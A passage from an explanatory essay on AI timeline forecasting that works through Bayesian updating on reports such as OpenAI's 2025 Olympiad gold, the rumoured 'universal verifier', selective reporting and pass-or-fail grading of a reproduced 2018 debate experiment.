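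| takes 20% more time | 13 years |

Two forecasters who agree on the date of full automation could thus disagree by more than ten years about the timing of what follows. Showing that AI research is easy or hard to verify would not resolve their disagreement.

Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as learning poorly from few examples to disappear quickly once AI does the research. On that view, verifiability matters mainly until research is automated, much as it does in Patel's forecast. If automated research speeds up AI progress less than Kokotajlo expects, as Erdil thinks, those weaknesses could last much longer, and a lack of graded attempts would keep slowing AI down in other fields.

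Erdil expects substantial near-term progress. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that even his lower probability was high enough to require serious planning.

To separate the sources of disagreement, the table shows what would change, under each forecaster's account, if a developer found a reliable way to train research judgement to the level of the best human experts.

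| Forecast | What better judgement would change | What could still slow progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | it would remove the main obstacle he found in his own projects, and could bring full automation forward by years | growth in computing power, which he expected to start slowing within about three years |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | it would shorten the time between automated coding and automated research | the date of automated coding, and the time needed to train each new model |
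| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | it would make full automation in 2027 more likely, though he already expected it | weaker feedback than he expects |
| Erdil, November 2026 | it would meet one condition for an intelligence explosion | fixed computing power and limited real data |

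## How a forecaster should update on a new report

News about hard-to-verify tasks is usually ambiguous, because a company may announce a striking result in one field without showing that the same training would work in others. A forecaster has to judge how much the news raises the probability that a general training method exists, and then how much such a method would change their AI timeline.

### From a result to a date

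Bayes' rule covers the first step. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the method exists / chance of the report if it doesn't)

To update on a report, a forecaster multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some developer has a general method for training models on hard-to-verify work. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A company then announces a result that is twice as likely if the method exists as if it doesn't. The odds double to 0.5, which is a probability of about 33%.

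For the second step, suppose the forecaster thinks AI research has a 60% chance of being automated by a certain date if the method exists, and a 25% chance if it doesn't. The overall forecast is the average of the two, weighted by how likely the method is:

forecast = 60% × P(method) + 25% × (1 − P(method))

The announcement moves this forecast only from 32% to 37%. Suppose a stronger result follows, in which a model succeeds in a field with no exact check and the experts who grade its work don't know that a model produced it. If that result is five times as likely when the method exists as when it doesn't, the odds that the method exists rise from 0.5 to 2.5. That is a probability of 71%, and it raises the forecast to 50%.

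All these numbers are invented, but some of the pattern holds for any numbers. The forecast moves less than the belief about the method. In this example, it moves 35 points for every 100 and can't exceed 60%, however good the news is. How far it moves also depends on how much the forecaster thinks the method matters. The table shows how three forecasters with different views would update on the same two reports.

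| View | Forecast if the method exists | Forecast if it doesn't | Before | After the first report | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing checks are the main obstacle | 50% | 5% | 14% | 20% | 37% |
| The example above | 60% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 50% |
| Easy-to-verify work is enough | 60% | 55% | 56% | 57% | 59% |

A forecaster who shares Patel's view should barely change their timelines in response to either report, while one who shares Karpathy's should change them a lot in response to both. This is true even if they agree completely about what the results show.

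### What makes a report informative

The likelihood ratio depends on how easily the report could have appeared without a general method. In a field where answers can be checked exactly, ordinary RLVR might well have produced the result, so the ratio is close to 1. Success at planning research or running a business would be harder to explain by ordinary RLVR.

How far a forecaster should update on a reported success also depends on how reliably it was graded. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at some task if the method exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't. With perfect grading, a reported success is five times as likely if the method exists. If the grader passes 90% of real successes but also 20% of failures, the chances of a reported success become 55% and 27%, so it is only about twice as likely if the method exists. When a company grades its own work or picks the graders,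 outsiders have less reason to assume that few failures were passed.

Unreported failures can weaken the evidence even more. If a company tries its technique in several fields and announces only a success, the announcement becomes likely whether or not the technique is general. The table still uses chances of 50% and 10% per field, and assumes perfect grading and independent attempts.

| Fields tried | Chance of at least one success with the method | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
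| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 56% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3.2 | 45% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 1.1 | 22% |

If the company disclosed that it had tried ten fields and succeeded in exactly one, that record would be evidence against a general method. The record is about 40 times as likely without such a method as with it, so the 20% probability that the company has one would fall below 1%.

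In July 2025, Tao pointed out that a team that does badly in a contest can withdraw silently, so nobody learns it took part. His remarks are quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a round-up of reactions. Mossel (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The Refutability Gap* about claims that language models have discovered new science. In October 2026, a panel of mathematical advisers set up by OpenAI recommended that AI companies publish information on how they select their problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

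When a report discloses its method, a forecaster can more easily tell whether the technique is general or exploits some feature of a single field. Mossel would go much further and require companies to publish the training algorithm, the model, a searchable copy of the training data and the full transcript of people's work with the model, which would show how much of a discovery came from the prompts. Mossel argues that without these, claims of discovery aren't scientific, because nobody could refute them. But such a claim still deserves a small update from a forecaster, because it may be somewhat more likely to appear if it is true.

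It also matters whether the result carries over to models that people can use. OpenAI published strong test results for an early version of o3 in December 2024. The Information, citing two people involved, reported in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* that the gains largely vanished when researchers turned that version into a model that could chat with customers. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* notes that OpenAI had claimed over 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured only about 10% in April 2025. FrontierMath has definite answers, so lenient grading can't easily explain the difference. A result from an experimental model shows what is possible under some conditions, but it may be a poor guide to what will be in use a few months later.

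Finally, a forecaster who already expected a report has little left to learn from it. Bayes' rule sets a limit:

probability of the method after the report ≤ probability before / chance the forecaster gave to the report

If a forecaster thought the report was 85% likely, a 20% belief in the method can rise to at most 24%. If they thought it was 40% likely, the belief can rise to at most 50%. Surprise makes a large update possible but doesn't justify one by itself. A result that has a 4% chance if the method exists and a 2% chance if it doesn't is very surprising, but its likelihood ratio is only 2, the same as for a result with chances of 80% and 40%.

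The table applies these questions to two reports from the summer of 2025: OpenAI's Olympiad gold and the rumours of a "universal verifier" that followed it.

| Question | Olympiad gold | "Universal verifier" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How hard is the field to verify? | experts need time to grade a prose proof, but they agree on the grade | supposedly any field |
| Who graded the result? | three former medallists whom OpenAI hired | there was no public result to grade |
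| Did OpenAI disclose the method? | only in general terms | no, the press gave an outline |
| Did it reach released models? | not GPT-5, and OpenAI hasn't named a later one | nothing concrete by April 2026 |
| Could failures have gone unreported? | yes, though each problem allowed only one submission | yes |
| How far did people expect it? | a market gave about 40% to a gold medal for any AI | the Olympiad result had already suggested something like it |

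### How forecasters reacted to the Olympiad

Forecasters had made unusually clear predictions about the Olympiad, which makes it possible to compare their reactions with what they had expected.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Experts in the field | 2022 | 8.6% |
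| Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher | February 2022 | under 8% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI | February 2022 | over 16% |
| A market on the prediction site Manifold | shortly before the July 2025 announcement | about 40% |

The first two figures come from a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reports that AI progress on three other benchmarks also exceeded most participants' expectations.

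Anyone who compared the July 2025 gold-medal announcement with the 2022 forecasts would have overreacted, because expectations had already shifted much of the way. In one series of forecasts quoted in the round-up, the median date for a gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, and 2026 by July 2024. A forecaster who had followed those changes should already have made most of the update. The Manifold market had also reached about 85% before falling during the year, so the announcement partly restored an earlier expectation.

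This gives some support to people who said the result was already expected. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the commenter Cole Wyeth, who wrote that it "was obviously going to happen" and shouldn't change the mind of anyone who had been paying attention. Garrett Baker replied that expecting something eventually is different from expecting it now, from this particular company. Baker is right on this narrow point, because a market probability of 40% leaves plenty of room for an update, and a forecaster who thinks a result is inevitable can still learn from when it happens.

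The two also referred to different events. The market was on whether any AI would win gold, and a specialised system that wrote formal proofs would probably have counted. A general language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose was less likely to win gold, but its win would be more relevant to hard-to-verify work. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* gave separate forecasts for the two kinds of system. It gave Google's specialised AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold, and argued that even this might reveal nothing new. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve the third or sixth problem or find a creative solution.

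Language models then solved the third problem, so an event with a stated chance of 1 in 20 had occurred. But the forecast relied on the third problem being as hard as it normally is. Epoch AI's follow-up, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), compares difficulty using ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, where a higher rating means a harder problem.

| Problem | Chen's rating | Did OpenAI's and Google's models solve it? |
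| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | 20 | yes |
| 3 | 25 | yes |
| 4 | 15 | yes |
| 5 | 15 | yes |
| 6 | 50 | no |

Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A model that could solve problems rated up to 30 and a model that could solve problems rated up to 45 would both have solved exactly five problems in 2025. The contest therefore couldn't show whether the new training had produced a small improvement or a large one.

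Epoch AI also found little creativity in the solutions. On the third problem, the models took the straightforward approach that people take. On the first, a person can see at a glance that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle. Chen's solution covers this step in a sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, could sometimes solve the third problem when it made many attempts and judged them itself. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed to have reached the gold standard with the same model by using a better procedure for prompting it and checking its work, without further training.

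If that claim is right, a gold medal didn't require any new training method, which lowers the likelihood ratio considerably. The models' reliability was better evidence, since they had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. People can't check such proofs automatically but have well-developed standards for them, so Epoch AI thought their reliability could matter in other fields where experts can recognize good work. A ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for the whole announcement, which is the first report in the worked example.

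Google announced its own result two days later. A forecaster who gave it a separate likelihood ratio of 2 would have moved from 33% to 50%, but would have counted some of the evidence twice, because the same easy problems helped both companies. Google had also given its model some help specific to the Olympiad, and Brown said Google's approach differed somewhat from OpenAI's. Google's result therefore made it more likely that AI would soon write good proofs, but less likely that OpenAI's particular technique was responsible.

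More than three years earlier, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That would double the odds, from 0.33 to 0.67, which is a likelihood ratio of 2 on the date itself. In the worked example, doubling the odds of automation would take a report about eight times as likely if the method exists as if it doesn't. Christiano's larger update made sense in 2022 because a gold medal would have shown that AI in general was moving faster than he thought, whatever the training method.

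He also said in advance that he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. This happened, though by then many forecasters had gone well past 40% for other reasons. Such a commitment stops a forecaster from deciding afterward that the result was either decisive or meaningless.

Christiano also proposed in advance how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, which is log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of evidence in his favour. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano at first suggested that people who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought 1.05 times the weight was more reasonable, since neither had studied the question for long, and Christiano largely agreed. The 2022 tournament's results support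 this caution, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy across its 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

### What became of the "universal verifier"

The rumours that summer seemed to explain OpenAI's success. Some readers were unimpressed by the idea of one model grading another's answers, since researchers already used language models as judges. Others suspected that the journalists had missed a clever detail that made the method work better than it sounded.

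According to the rumours, OpenAI trained models with a language model as the grader, and this grader worked in every field. The first claim was already plausible, and the reports made it more so. They were much weaker evidence for the second, because the same stories might easily have arisen if OpenAI had built a good grader only for proofs. The reports also partly repeated what OpenAI had said about the Olympiad, so a forecaster who had already updated on that should have updated less on the reports.

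GPT-5 came out soon afterwards. Palazzolo's *GPT-5 Ushers In AI's 'Trough of Disillusionment'* reported that the model had improved in creative writing as well as programming. We would expect that kind of gain from a broad grader, but better pre-training or more human examples could also have produced it. In April 2026, The Decoder wrote that nothing concrete had shipped.

The lack of any public sign of a working universal verifier is weak evidence against one. Suppose that a working verifier would have had a 40% chance of becoming publicly identifiable by then, and that without one there was a 5% chance that people would mistake some product for it. The chance of seeing nothing is then 60% if a working verifier exists and 95% if it doesn't, a ratio of 0.63. A forecaster who had put the probability that one exists at 33% would lower it to 24%. Companies rarely explain how they train their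 models, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a method with no public name has failed.

A later account from inside OpenAI suggests that part of the idea survived. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a group responsible for the final stages of training, discussed GPT-5.5 in an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He said the company had applied tools built for verifiable rewards to RL on messy, real-world work. The interview also covers extending RL to law, medicine and finance through the choice of priorities and data, and describes evaluation as a bottleneck. This sounds more like building graders for each field than having one that works everywhere.

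Published research also suggests that the narrow claim in the rumours was probably right, but there is still no good public evidence for the broad one. DeepSeek trained a model that grades prose proofs well enough to supply a reward, but on the test of choosing between research proposals, the best model did barely better than chance.

### Reports of no progress

A forecaster who would become more confident after a success has to become less confident after a failure. If a success has a 50% chance when a belief is true and a 10% chance when it is false, a success raises a 20% belief to 56% and a failure lowers it to 12%. The forecaster expects a success 18% of the time, so the expected belief after the result is 0.18 × 56% + 0.82 × 12%, or about 20%, the same as before. People who update on successes but not on failures break this rule, as do people who update only on failures.

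A forecaster should ask the same questions about disappointing results as about impressive ones, including whether the tested model used the new method. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wouldn't release a model with gold-medal ability for many months. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that GPT-5 might therefore be well behind what OpenAI had internally. Greenblatt lengthened his timelines after GPT-5, partly for other reasons, but the model's shortcomings were little evidence about techniques it didn't use.

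A forecaster should also consider whether the test could have detected progress. Even if its pairs of proposals were independent, *TASTE* would show a statistically significant improvement only about 30% of the time when true accuracy had risen from 60% to 70%. The chance of seeing no significant improvement is therefore about 70% if there was real progress of this size, compared with about 97% if there was no progress. A forecaster who began with a 50% probability of such progress should lower it only to about 42% after seeing no significant improvement.

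Pass-or-fail grading can hide progress in a similar way. In August 2026 a researcher published the results of asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, a small network has to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both plan their moves by searching through possible continuations. The researcher gave each model three attempts and counted how many of 14 requirements for a correct reproduction each attempt met.

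Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed on a pass-or-fail standard, and most attempts from GPT-5 onward passed, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3 soon drifted off the task. GPT-3.5 could set up the network that recognises digits but made other basic errors, and GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders. One of o1's three attempts was the first to build a real search and debate. The attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle faults, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two players cooperate instead of compete. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

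If a model meets each of 14 requirements with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all is that probability to the fourteenth power. A small improvement on each requirement can therefore greatly increase the chance of meeting them all, which is why the change looked so sudden.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
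| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Going from 7 requirements met to 11 barely changes the pass rate, while going from 12.6 to 13.9 almost quadruples it. In the Transcript Desk's interview, Dubois said that progress had been fairly continuous but felt like a jump around December 2025, when models became reliable enough for OpenAI's staff to trust them with a significant part of their work. Someone who tries each new model on research ideas and rejects every idea could likewise miss years of improvement.

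The researcher also argued that the task would have looked unsuitable for RL in 2023, because the attempts were too poor for a grader to tell apart, and that some tasks now considered hard to verify may be similar. The argument works for this task, since the same 14 requirements became useful once models produced partial solutions. But this task was hard to grade only because models did so badly at it. The experiment had a known correct version, so someone could list what a good attempt needed, which nobody can do for a research direction whose value is still unknown.

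The study covers one task and 36 attempts, and it deserves the same scrutiny as a company's announcement. The researcher chose the task, wrote the requirements and knew the outcome. A task on which models had stalled at 10 requirements for three years would not have made the same point. The 2018 paper was also public, so newer models may have been trained on more discussion of it, or even on code for it.

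A rising partial score therefore doesn't guarantee later success. If 13 of the requirements are routine and the last calls for judgement that isn't improving, the average number met can rise to 13 while the pass rate stays at zero. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents still earned high partial scores on the longest tasks but almost never finished them. To tell hidden progress from a plateau, a forecaster needs to know which requirements models still fail and whether newer models fail them less often.
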